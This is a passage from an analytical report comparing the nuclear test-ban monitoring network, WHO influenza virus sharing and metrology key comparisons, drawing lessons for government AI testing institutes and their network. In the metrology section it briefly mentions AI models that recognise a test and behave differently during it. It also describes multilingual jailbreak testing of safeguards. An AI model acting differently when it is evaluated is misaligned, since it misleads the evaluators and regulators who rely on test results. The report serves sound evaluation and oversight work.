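Smaller states stay involved partly because the stations have other uses, so even a country that never expects a nuclear test nearby can benefit from its contribution every year. By the end of 2025, 22 countries had agreements to use the network's data for tsunami warnings, with Cuba and Peru the latest to join. About 120 stations supply these data, and the warning centres say they can identify dangerous earthquakes better and raise the alarm sooner. Researchers also use the data, for example to study whales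 and the climate.

### The silence of the Russian stations

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company at a military site on the White Sea. Outside analysts concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Kremlin later appeared to confirm it. Two days after the explosion, the two nearest of the network's seven radionuclide stations in Russia, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data.

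The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation in which the stations went offline just before any radioactive particles were likely to reach them, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). By 13 August five of the seven stations were offline. Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues", Webb reports in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019).

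A week later the stations at Peleduy and Bilibino, both in the far east of Siberia, resumed transmission and began to send the readings that had not reached Vienna. Zerbo thanked the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation", TASS reported. Because the two stations could send old readings, they must have kept recording, and only the transmission had stopped. Either a technical fault or a decision to cut the connection could explain that. An American expert told DW that Russia appeared to have withheld the data to hide what the accident had released. The failure of several stations within days makes her explanation more likely than coincidence, though nobody outside Russia has proved it.

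Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also made the legal argument that sending data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO had no mandate to look into weapons development. The second point has some merit, because a missile accident is not a nuclear test. But the filters at a radionuclide station collect whatever is in the air, including evidence of military activities that the treaty does not cover. A host country may therefore want to switch off a station even when it has kept to the test ban.

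Because the CTBTO was operating provisionally, it had no way to force Russia to transmit data, but it could notice the gap immediately and tell the other members. Zerbo's public messages then drew attention to the gap. Russia accused the organisation of meddling but kept its stations in the network.

### Withdrawal and the new dispute over testing

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* explains that Russia did this to match the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and continued to run its stations.

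Russia even finished building its stations. A few weeks later, the CTBTO announced in *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data* that it had certified a seismic station on Sakhalin, the last of Russia's 32 facilities. The project had taken 13 years and involved the Russian defence ministry. At one point builders had to stop until a patch of protected lilies had been moved. By then the war in Ukraine had badly damaged relations between Russia and most of the network's Western members, but technical cooperation continued. In 2025 the CTBTO held a training course for station operators at Dubna, where one of the silent stations stands.

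The testing moratorium came under pressure in October 2025, when President Trump said that the United States would start testing again. Russia made similar threats. Trump also accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency had made a similar accusation in 2019, saying that Russia was probably breaking the moratorium with very small tests. By that November, the United States had offered no credible evidence, Bugos wrote in *Frustrations Surface at CTBT Conference* (2019).

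The network may be unable to settle accusations of this kind. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but distant instruments can't detect them all. In the formula above, a magnitude of 4 corresponds to about 250 tonnes of TNT in hard rock. A weapons laboratory can learn something from an experiment that releases the energy of a few kilograms of TNT, which no foreign seismic station would detect. Inspectors might find traces at the site, but they have no right to visit until the treaty enters into force.

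The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not look likely to enter into force soon. By November 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga. It still needed ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect, including the United States, Russia, China and India. More than 90% of the monitoring network's planned facilities were running.

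The network has done better at deterring larger tests, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the moratorium. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. Robert Floyd, who leads the CTBTO, warned in April 2026 that if one country resumed testing, others would follow (Lederer, 2026, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*). The stations would almost certainly detect a full-scale test within minutes, but any response would be up to governments.

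## How influenza laboratories share viruses and data

Influenza viruses change so quickly that a vaccine can lose much of its effect within a year or two. Manufacturers need about six months to produce a new one, so scientists must choose which viruses it should target long before the season starts. Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated the laboratories that gather the evidence for this choice, a network now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS). Its members exchange viruses as well as measurements, and companies can use the viruses to make vaccines for sale. The members eventually argued over who benefited, as the weather services did over the commercial use of free data.

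### From a patient to a vaccine

National influenza centres in over 130 countries collect samples from patients and do the first tests. The network processes more than 12 million samples a year, according to AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026). The national centres send a small selection to seven collaborating centres, including those in Atlanta, Beijing and Melbourne, which study the viruses in much more detail. WHO pays for the shipping.

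Suppose a doctor in Lima swabs the nose of a patient with a fever. The national centre tests the swab for influenza genes to identify the type of virus. If the virus looks ordinary, the centre may include it in its next batch of typical samples. If the tests can't identify the type, the centre should send the sample abroad at once, because it could contain a new virus capable of causing a pandemic. A collaborating centre then grows the virus, reads its genes and measures how well existing antibodies recognise it.

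The standard measurement relies on the fact that influenza viruses make red blood cells clump together, while antibodies that recognise the virus prevent this. Laboratory staff take blood serum from a ferret that has recovered from the current vaccine virus. They dilute it by half again and again until it no longer stops the clumping. In an invented example, the serum still works against the vaccine virus at a dilution of 1 in 640, but against the Lima virus only at 1 in 80. The difference in doublings is:

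log₂(640 / 80) = 3

A twofold difference is within the normal error of the test, but an eightfold drop usually means that the virus has changed enough for the vaccine to need updating. Laboratories can compare their results only if they use equivalent serum and reference viruses. The network therefore supplies its members with reagents and reference panels, according to WHO.

WHO convenes experts twice a year to recommend vaccine strains, in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern. In February 2026 about 50 scientists spent a week in Istanbul reviewing how the virus was evolving, how well the last vaccine had worked and which strains would be easiest to mass-produce, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). Laboratories then give manufacturers versions of the chosen viruses that grow well in eggs or cells.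 National regulators make the final decision for their own countries. The Lima virus would probably not end up in the vaccine, but it could help show that viruses like it were spreading.

All members get the recommendation, but in the mid-2000s many members could not get the vaccine. Companies then made some 250 to 300 million doses a year, mostly for people in rich countries (Garrett and Fidler, 2007, *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*).

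### Indonesia stops sending samples

In July 2005, Indonesia identified its first human cases of H5N1, a bird flu virus that kills a large share of the people it infects. The government at first sent its samples to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Hong Kong University, but it stopped in December 2006, or in January 2007 by its own account.

CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises a journal article in which Indonesian officials explained their decision. WHO had said in guidance from March 2005 that its laboratories would not pass samples outside the network or publish results without the supplying country's permission. But from April 2006, foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at conferences without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesian colleagues co-authorship only when a paper was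 almost finished. In late 2006, a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given to the network.

*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that WHO also admitted that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries they came from. Indonesia had reason to doubt that it would get any of the resulting products. In 2005 its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, struggled to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu because rich countries with no human cases were stockpiling it (Elbe, 2010, *Haggling over viruses*).

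Supari wanted a formal contract recognising the viruses as Indonesian, and better access to vaccines for all developing countries. In February 2007 WHO offered her a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She refused because she regarded the offer as charity and wanted a share of the benefits as a right. The 112 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement later backed her cause. She also accused the United States of using virus samples to develop biological weapons, a claim Elbe calls outlandish. Some Indonesian officials suspected that she was using the dispute to distract from other political failures. Even if they were right, the network had broken its own rules.

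The legal position was unclear because the network had developed without a treaty. The International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks, required countries to share "public health information". The United States argued that this included viruses, while Indonesia said that information did not include biological material. Indonesia also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over their genetic resources. Fidler objects that the convention's drafters wanted to protect plants and animals that countries had looked after, whereas H5N1 had spread to Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it. That is a fair reading of the convention's purpose, but it does not explain why Indonesia should supply companies with viruses for free.

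The refusal hurt the network because Indonesia had more human H5N1 cases and deaths than any other country. In 2007 it sent only a handful of samples, according to CIDRAP's *CDC expecting H5N1 samples from Indonesia* (2008). Three of them, which arrived in May, contained no viable virus. In February 2008 it sent 15 more from two patients, on condition that nobody used them for a vaccine without its agreement. WHO could still count Indonesian cases because it had accepted the national laboratory's confirmations since May 2007. But the collaborating centres could not properly track whether the virus was becoming more contagious or resistant to drugs, or keep candidate vaccines up to date. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic in those years, so nobody knows how much the missing samples would have hampered the response to one.

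Indonesia had leverage only because others could not easily get the virus elsewhere. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* notes that Brazilian law delayed access to Zika samples in 2016, but that American researchers no longer needed them once the virus reached Puerto Rico. States without AI developers have no comparable leverage.

Elbe blames the dispute partly on governments treating bird flu as a security threat. Treating it that way raised money and attention, but it also led rich countries to stockpile medicines and made the samples valuable enough to bargain with. Governments that treat frontier AI as a security matter could likewise start bargaining over test results they might otherwise have shared.

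### A contract for viruses

Negotiations took four years. In October 2009, 74 member states still disagreed on intellectual property, benefit sharing and the contract for transferring viruses. In May 2011 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal influenza or other diseases.

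The framework uses two standard contracts. The first governs transfers between laboratories in the network, which agree not to seek patents on the viruses themselves. The second, WHO's *SMTA 2*, governs transfers to anyone outside the network. It requires vaccine and antiviral manufacturers to choose at least two commitments from a list, which includes donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, reserving doses at affordable prices, and licensing technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Makers of diagnostic tests, universities and other recipients choose from different options.

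The words "as it comes off the production line" matter because a donation made after rich countries had filled their orders could arrive a year too late. An online system also records where each virus goes, so a country can see who has received its samples. This addresses Indonesia's complaint that it learned about the Australian vaccine from a journalist.

Companies that use the network also pay an annual partnership contribution in cash. The framework set the total at about USD 28 million a year, half the network's estimated running costs. By the framework's fifteenth anniversary in 2026, the contributions had totalled USD 350 million and supported 86 countries, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The money has paid for laboratories, surveillance, regulators and pandemic planning, among other things, and WHO keeps some of it for the next pandemic. Huvos (2026), in *Message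 from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, acknowledges that the funds are limited and can only supplement other sources.

WHO says that more than 100 recipients have signed the second contract and that it has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. AMSA International puts this at over 900 million doses, from contracts that also cover antivirals, diagnostics and syringes. If each person needed two doses, that would protect about 450 million people, or roughly one in eighteen worldwide. Indonesia therefore won a real but modest concession. The promises are also untested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. In an emergency, a government could ban vaccine exports before a local manufacturer had delivered WHO's share.

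The contracts are also weak because a company may no longer need the physical virus. If it has the genetic sequence, it can make the relevant parts itself and may never have to sign one. The rules for sequence data have therefore become as important as the rules for samples.

### GISAID and conditions on data

In 2006, scientists who had sequenced a bird flu virus had two main choices. They could deposit the sequence in GenBank, a public database that anyone can use anonymously and without conditions, but a better-equipped laboratory might then use it to publish first. Or they could put it in a private database at Los Alamos, where only a small group of laboratories could see it and most researchers could not.

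GISAID, which began in May 2008, offered a compromise. Contributors keep their rights over the data, and anyone can get free access by giving their name and accepting the terms. Users must credit the laboratories that supplied the data and make their best efforts to collaborate with them. They may not pass the data to anyone who has not registered. Indonesia, which was still restricting its samples, agreed to share sequences this way. In January 2020 Chinese laboratories used GISAID to share some of the first genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, and laboratories worldwide have since added many millions more.

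Many scientists dislike the restrictions, and in early 2021 hundreds of them signed an open letter urging colleagues to put coronavirus genomes in fully open databases, where researchers could combine and republish them freely. GISAID argued that many laboratories, particularly in poorer countries, share quickly only because its terms protect them. The amount of data GISAID attracted supports this, but does not show how many of those laboratories would have refused to use an open database.

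The criticism of GISAID's governance is harder to answer. In 2023 the journal *Science* reported that researchers had lost access without a clear explanation, and that outsiders could not tell who made decisions or how much control the founder, Peter Bogner, had. That March, GISAID suspended a group of scientists who had analysed Chinese sequences from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID said they had broken its terms by publishing their analysis while the Chinese researchers' own paper was under review. The scientists said they had offered to collaborate, and soon regained access.

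GISAID says it enforces the same terms for everyone and must do so to keep contributors' trust. But "best efforts" is a vague standard, and GISAID both wrote it and decided whether users had met it. An independent appeals body could solve much of this problem without weakening contributors' rights. AI testers may also need one, since a company that gives foreign testers access to a model can set the conditions and withdraw access.

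### The unfinished pandemic agreement

COVID-19 exposed the same inequality in access to vaccines, but the 2011 framework did not apply because the virus was not influenza. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which would extend the exchange of viruses for benefits to other pathogens. Participating manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their vaccines, treatments and tests to WHO during a pandemic emergency, according to Munoz Tellez (2025). But the Assembly left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted that annex.

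WHO member states missed the original May 2026 deadline for the annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports a dispute over anonymous access to sequences, which developed countries favour. Anonymous access would let researchers work without delay, but WHO could not easily tell which company had used a sequence and owed something in return. Two groups of mostly developing countries want the annex to include draft contracts, so that they know what users will owe before they agree to share.

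According to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), negotiators were also still discussing in September 2026 which laboratories and databases should take part and whether to exclude influenza viruses. Excluding them could keep influenza under the existing framework and avoid reopening a system that works. After another round of talks in November, member states again promised to finish the annex, this time for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

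### The United States leaves WHO

The United States formally left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. It had been WHO's largest funder and hosted one of the main collaborating centres, at the CDC in Atlanta. NPR reports that the loss of American money reduced virus shipments in 2025. Several rich countries then paid for shipments, and by February 2026 Wenqing Zhang, WHO's head of respiratory threats, said laboratories were sharing more samples than before. The higher total is reassuring, but there could still be gaps in particular countries.

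A month after the withdrawal, CDC scientists joined the strain-selection meeting in Istanbul by video. The US health department said they would share data and technical advice, and that this did not change its position on leaving WHO. The United States could hardly get equivalent data by itself, because next winter's viruses may already be spreading in countries where it has no laboratories. The other members also wanted the CDC's data and expertise. The technical work therefore continued without US membership, but the United States may have less influence over which viruses go into the vaccine. In September 2026, WHO recommended strains for the southern hemisphere's 2027 season.

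## How national measurement institutes make their results comparable

Influenza laboratories can compare their results because they share reference viruses and serum. National measurement institutes solve the same problem for physical quantities, from the weight of a lorry to the radiation dose in a hospital. They work in metrology, the science of measurement, under a treaty called the Metre Convention, signed on 20 May 1875. The treaty created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), a laboratory outside Paris that kept the original metre and kilogram and compared each country's copies with them.

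The bureau is still small, with about 70 permanent staff, because the national institutes do most of the measuring. BIPM had 64 member states at the end of 2025, and Azerbaijan has joined since. BIPM's *Member States* lists the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, among others. Each state has one vote at the General Conference, the members' meeting that makes the main decisions.

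Countries could share a unit and still reject one another's measurements. An exporter might have to pay for a second calibration abroad, where another laboratory checked the same instrument against its own standard. In October 1999 the directors of national institutes therefore signed an arrangement to recognise one another's calibration certificates. The original signatories came from 38 member states and two international organisations, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). The arrangement now covers 259 institutes.

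The CIPM, the committee that supervises BIPM, drew up the arrangement, *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999). It is explicitly not a diplomatic treaty and creates no legal obligations, and an institute can leave with six months' notice. A country's regulators can still refuse a foreign certificate even if its institute has signed. The arrangement only gives governments a technical basis for wider agreements on trade and regulation. AI institutes could sign a similar arrangement without waiting for a treaty.

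### What an institute has to show

An institute that wants others to recognise its certificates has to take part in comparisons. In a key comparison, several laboratories measure the same object to see how closely their results agree. The BIPM then publishes each institute's degree of equivalence, which is the difference between its result and a reference value, along with the uncertainty of that difference.

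The institute also needs a quality system, with documented procedures and regular checks on its own work. It can have an accreditation body assess the system or choose another way of assuring quality. It then declares which measurements it offers and how uncertain each one is. Other institutes in its region review these claims, sometimes with a visit. A joint committee of the regions and BIPM then analyses the claims before they enter a free public database. By 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 declared services, according to *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review, 2016). BIPM (2026) reports that Azerbaijan's institute, which joined the arrangement in 2015, has since taken part in 11 comparisons and declared 35 services.

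If an institute's result stays too far from the reference value and nobody can explain why, the database records the deviation. The institute must then withdraw the service or state a larger uncertainty for it. An institute can therefore stay in the system if it admits to a large uncertainty, but it risks public embarrassment if it exaggerates its precision.

It also matters when participants see each other's results. Under *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data* (Bich, Cox and colleagues, 2002), if a result looks odd, the institute coordinating the comparison asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic, but does not reveal whether the result is too high or too low, or by how much. If the laboratory finds no error, the result stands. Once everyone has seen the full set, participants can change or remove results only if they all agree and something clearly went wrong,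 such as damage to the object being measured. AI institutes could adopt this rule almost unchanged. It would help because a tester who knows the others' scores can easily find a reason to adjust a prompt.

### The arithmetic of a comparison

Each institute i reports a value xᵢ and a standard uncertainty uᵢ, which is roughly the typical size of its error. The reference value is a weighted average:

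x_R = Σ(xᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

An institute with half the uncertainty gets four times the weight. The uncertainty of the reference value follows from:

1/u²(x_R) = Σ(1/uᵢ²)

The degree of equivalence consists of the deviation dᵢ and its expanded uncertainty U(dᵢ):

dᵢ = xᵢ − x_R

U(dᵢ) = 2√(uᵢ² − u²(x_R))

The factor of 2 gives about 95% confidence if the errors follow a normal distribution. Uncertainties usually add, but the formula has a minus sign because each institute's result is part of the reference value. The two therefore tend to move together, so the difference between them varies less.

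Before anyone relies on these figures, a chi-squared test checks whether the results are consistent:

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x_R)² / uᵢ²

With N institutes, the test has N − 1 degrees of freedom. It fails if chance alone would produce a value at least this large less than 5% of the time.

In a hypothetical example, three institutes test the same AI model and report its success rate on a set of tasks. The reference value is 0.645, with a standard uncertainty of 0.013.

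| Institute | Success rate | Standard uncertainty | Deviation | Expanded uncertainty of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.02 | −0.025 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.03 | −0.065 | 0.054 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.02 | +0.055 | 0.031 |

The three contributions to chi-squared are:

χ² = 1.6 + 4.8 + 7.4 = 13.8

With two degrees of freedom, any value above 6.0 fails the test. A value as high as 13.8 would occur by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons, so the institutes have to look for differences in method. B and C are both further from the reference value than their uncertainties allow. Comparing the institutes in pairs is more informative. A and B differ by 0.04, within the 0.072 that their uncertainties allow, but C is 0.08 above A, which exceeds the limit of 0.057 for that pair.

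*The evaluation of key comparison data* (Cox, 2007) addresses how to find the largest group of results that agree. Here that group is A and B, and leaving out C would lower the reference value to 0.61. But two institutes can share a mistake, so C should not have to withdraw just because it is outnumbered.

Suppose C used a second AI model to grade the answers, and this judge was too generous. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which corrects a pass rate for a grader's mistakes:

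p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here q is the pass rate the judge reports, s is the share of right answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If C's judge accepts 98% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, then:

p = (0.70 − 0.25) / (0.98 − 0.25) = 0.616

The corrected result agrees with A and B. The correction also raises C's standard uncertainty from 0.02 to at least 0.027, and by more if C has only rough estimates of s and f. C can find those two shares by having people grade a sample of the same answers.

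If C's judge turns out to be sound, the other institutes will need to find out which tasks C's model solved and theirs did not. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results question by question in a standard form, which would make this much easier. But the questions have to stay secret, so a network could instead share these results confidentially among its members.

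### When the kilograms disagree

Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder in a vault at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The current definition uses a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, so any institute with suitable equipment can produce its own kilogram. Some use a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. Others calculate the number of atoms in a sphere of very pure silicon. When institutes' results disagree, metrologists sometimes fail to find the cause.

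The resulting kilograms differ by more than the institutes' stated uncertainties can explain. BIPM's *CCM.M-K8.2021* records the decision that institutes should calibrate other people's weights from an agreed "consensus value" until their own kilograms agree better. Stock, Okubo and colleagues (2026) reported the third comparison, which helped to set the current value. According to NIST, the American measurement institute, that value has been 1 kilogram minus 12 micrograms, relative to the old cylinder, since 1 March 2026.

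The consensus value is the plain average of three reference values, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms that the experts set ad hoc. This compromise keeps weights consistent around the world while the institutes look for the cause of their disagreement. AI institutes could likewise publish an interim result with a wide uncertainty, as long as they also published the disagreement behind it.

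### What changes when the object is an AI model

A key comparison needs an object that stays the same as it travels. An AI model can be better for this than a metal weight if its developer publishes the model's parameters, because every institute can keep an identical copy that never wears out. With a closed model, testers depend on a company's servers, and the company may update the model between two tests. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that different providers can also serve the same model with different abilities. Even when testers turn off randomness in the model's word choice, the output can vary between runs.

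Institutes could remove some differences in their scores by using the same prompt, tools and token budget, which limits how much text the model can produce on a task. But a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak. Each institute could instead try to get the model's best performance in its own way, just as the kilogram laboratories use different instruments.

If they choose the second approach, a weighted average is the wrong summary. A laboratory weighing a metal cylinder is about as likely to overestimate its mass as to underestimate it. A tester looking for an AI model's best performance is more likely to underestimate it, because missing an ability is easier than producing one the model does not have. If checks find no leaked answers or generous grading behind C's score, C may simply have been better at testing. For a dangerous ability, governments should then give the most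 weight to the highest well-supported score, even if two other institutes report lower ones. The median that Bich and colleagues recommend when results conflict does not solve this, because it also relies on errors being equally likely in both directions.

The formulas also require independent results. If the institutes all use the same questions and the answer key contains mistakes, their results will agree but all be wrong. If they use different questions, they no longer measure quite the same thing.

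AI tests also become less useful over time. Questions leak into training data, and a test on which every strong model scores 98% cannot show which one is better. The 1999 arrangement links its regional comparisons to the worldwide ones through institutes that take part in both, and a similar technique could help with AI tests. Evaluators could run a group of models on both the old test and the new one, then use the models' scores to link the two scales. They would have to do this before the old test became too easy, and repeat it often, since each link adds some uncertainty.

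Metrology has never had to work at that speed. The best optical clocks are up to 100 times more accurate than the current definition of the second allows. But BIPM's members have not agreed which atoms a new definition should use, according to its *Projets de résolution*, the draft resolutions for the General Conference of October 2026. They hope to vote on a new definition in 2030.

Key comparisons do not protect against models that recognise a test and behave differently during it. Three institutes could run a perfect comparison and agree on a score that is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. They would need other evidence, such as records of real use.

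Many evaluators do not yet use basic statistical methods. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found that only 16% of the studies used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

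Those who do report an uncertainty may underestimate it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed that when several questions concern the same passage of text, the correct standard error can be over three times the usual figure. In the three-institute example, tripling every uncertainty would reduce chi-squared from 13.8 to 1.5, and the disagreement would disappear.

### Whether AI capability is a quantity

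Metrologists are starting to take an interest in AI. BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) shows that the General Conference passed a resolution on digital metrology in October 2026. The draft resolution invited institutes to work on "AI quality metrics" but did not specify what they would measure. Sceptics doubt that there is a quantity to measure.

The psychologist Joel Michell raised the same objection to his own field in the 1990s, arguing that psychologists gave people scores for mental abilities without testing whether those abilities were quantities. Institutes can check whether they get the same success rate on a fixed set of tasks, but a rise from 60% to 70% may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 80% to 90%.

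Item response theory, a method from educational testing, tries to deal with this by estimating the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply P depends on the gap between θ and b. When θ equals b, P is 50%. Two models that answered different questions can then be compared on one scale, provided some of the questions or models overlap.

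The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving *a*. Someone has to choose two fixed points, as the makers of the Celsius scale did with the freezing and boiling points of water. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which fits poorly if the model solves advanced mathematics problems but makes mistakes a child would notice.

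The lack of a physical unit is a limited problem, because the 1999 arrangement already allows for measurements that are hard to relate to standard units, such as some in chemistry. In exceptional cases, the institutes can publish only the differences between pairs of laboratories, without a reference value.

Metrologists also work with quantities defined by a measurement procedure. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) cites in its audit of AI rankings, calls these ordinal quantities. One of its examples is Rockwell hardness, which engineers measure by pressing a diamond cone into a metal with a set force. They can say that one steel is harder than another, but not that it is twice as hard. For now, AI scores are probably ordinal too. Institutes could usefully agree that one model outperforms another under a stated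 procedure, but a treaty limit on models "twice as capable" as today's would have no clear meaning.

Some researchers are trying to measure AI ability in physical units instead of only ranking models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and estimated, in minutes or hours, the length of task that each AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate depends on which people did the tasks and which tasks the researchers chose, and it becomes guesswork for a model that can handle the longest tasks in the set.

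In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated test questions on 18 scales for what they demand, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. They used these ratings to build ability profiles of 15 language models, which let them predict which unfamiliar questions a model would get right, often more accurately than methods without the scales. This is the best answer so far to sceptics who doubt that ability scores mean anything, because a meaningless score should not predict results on new questions. However, an AI model supplied the ratings, and the predictions concerned test questions, which are much easier to score than the work of an agent with access to other people's computers.

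## The international network of government AI testing institutes

In 2024 governments began building a network for AI that is similar in purpose to the metrologists' network but much looser. Its ten members are AI institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). China is not a member, though it takes part in the networks for weather, nuclear tests, influenza and metrology.

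### From Seoul to San Diego

The British and American governments announced the first two AI institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first AI safety summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a Statement of Intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The institutes launched their network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the Seoul signatories, except Germany and Italy, plus Kenya.

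The founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), is short and cautiously worded. The members "plan" to share research, build common testing practices, work towards shared interpretations of test results and help other countries take part. They may also share results from their own domestic tests. All four plans are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so an institute could share nothing without breaking a commitment. By contrast, WMO's members "shall" exchange core weather data.

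NAAIMES has no treaty. Neither its mission statement nor the British government's announcement of the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, mentions a budget, a secretariat or voting rules. The United States chaired the network at first, and the UK took over as coordinator in December 2025. The network seems to depend on whatever staff and money the national institutes can spare.

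Some of the institutes have little staff or money to spare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The American centre gets USD 10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's and its staff at more than three times. On either estimate, the United States spends far less on its institute than the UK does, although it has most of the leading AI companies and the UK has almost none.

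The network's new name followed a change in politics. The UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in early 2025. That June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Six months later, the network also dropped "Safety" from its name and narrowed its focus to the science of measurement.

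The narrower focus probably helped to keep the United States in the network. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government justified CAISI's participation by saying it would promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The seismologists who designed the test-ban network had also kept a narrow focus, leaving the political question to others.

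### What the institutes have tested together

The members have carried out three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot, done in time for the San Francisco launch. Experts from the United States, the UK and Singapore led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They tested its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented details when answering questions about a text it was given. The most useful finding was that small differences in testing method could change the scores.

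The second exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The United States is the only network member not listed.

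The institutes tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people reviewed them.

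The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the gaps depended on the type of harm. The AI grader and the human reviewers also disagreed, more in some cases than in others. This makes the first finding harder to interpret. In an invented example, a model answers acceptably 90% of the time in both English and Telugu. The grader wrongly rejects 2% of the acceptable English answers and 12% of the acceptable Telugu ones, but never accepts a bad answer. The scores are then:

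English: 0.90 × 0.98 = 88%

Telugu: 0.90 × 0.88 = 79%

The model looks less safe in Telugu only because of the grader. An institute needs Telugu speakers to discover this, which gives a small country with no frontier developer a practical reason to join the network and larger countries a reason to want it there. Native speakers can also spot a prompt that is correct word for word but makes no sense in the local culture.

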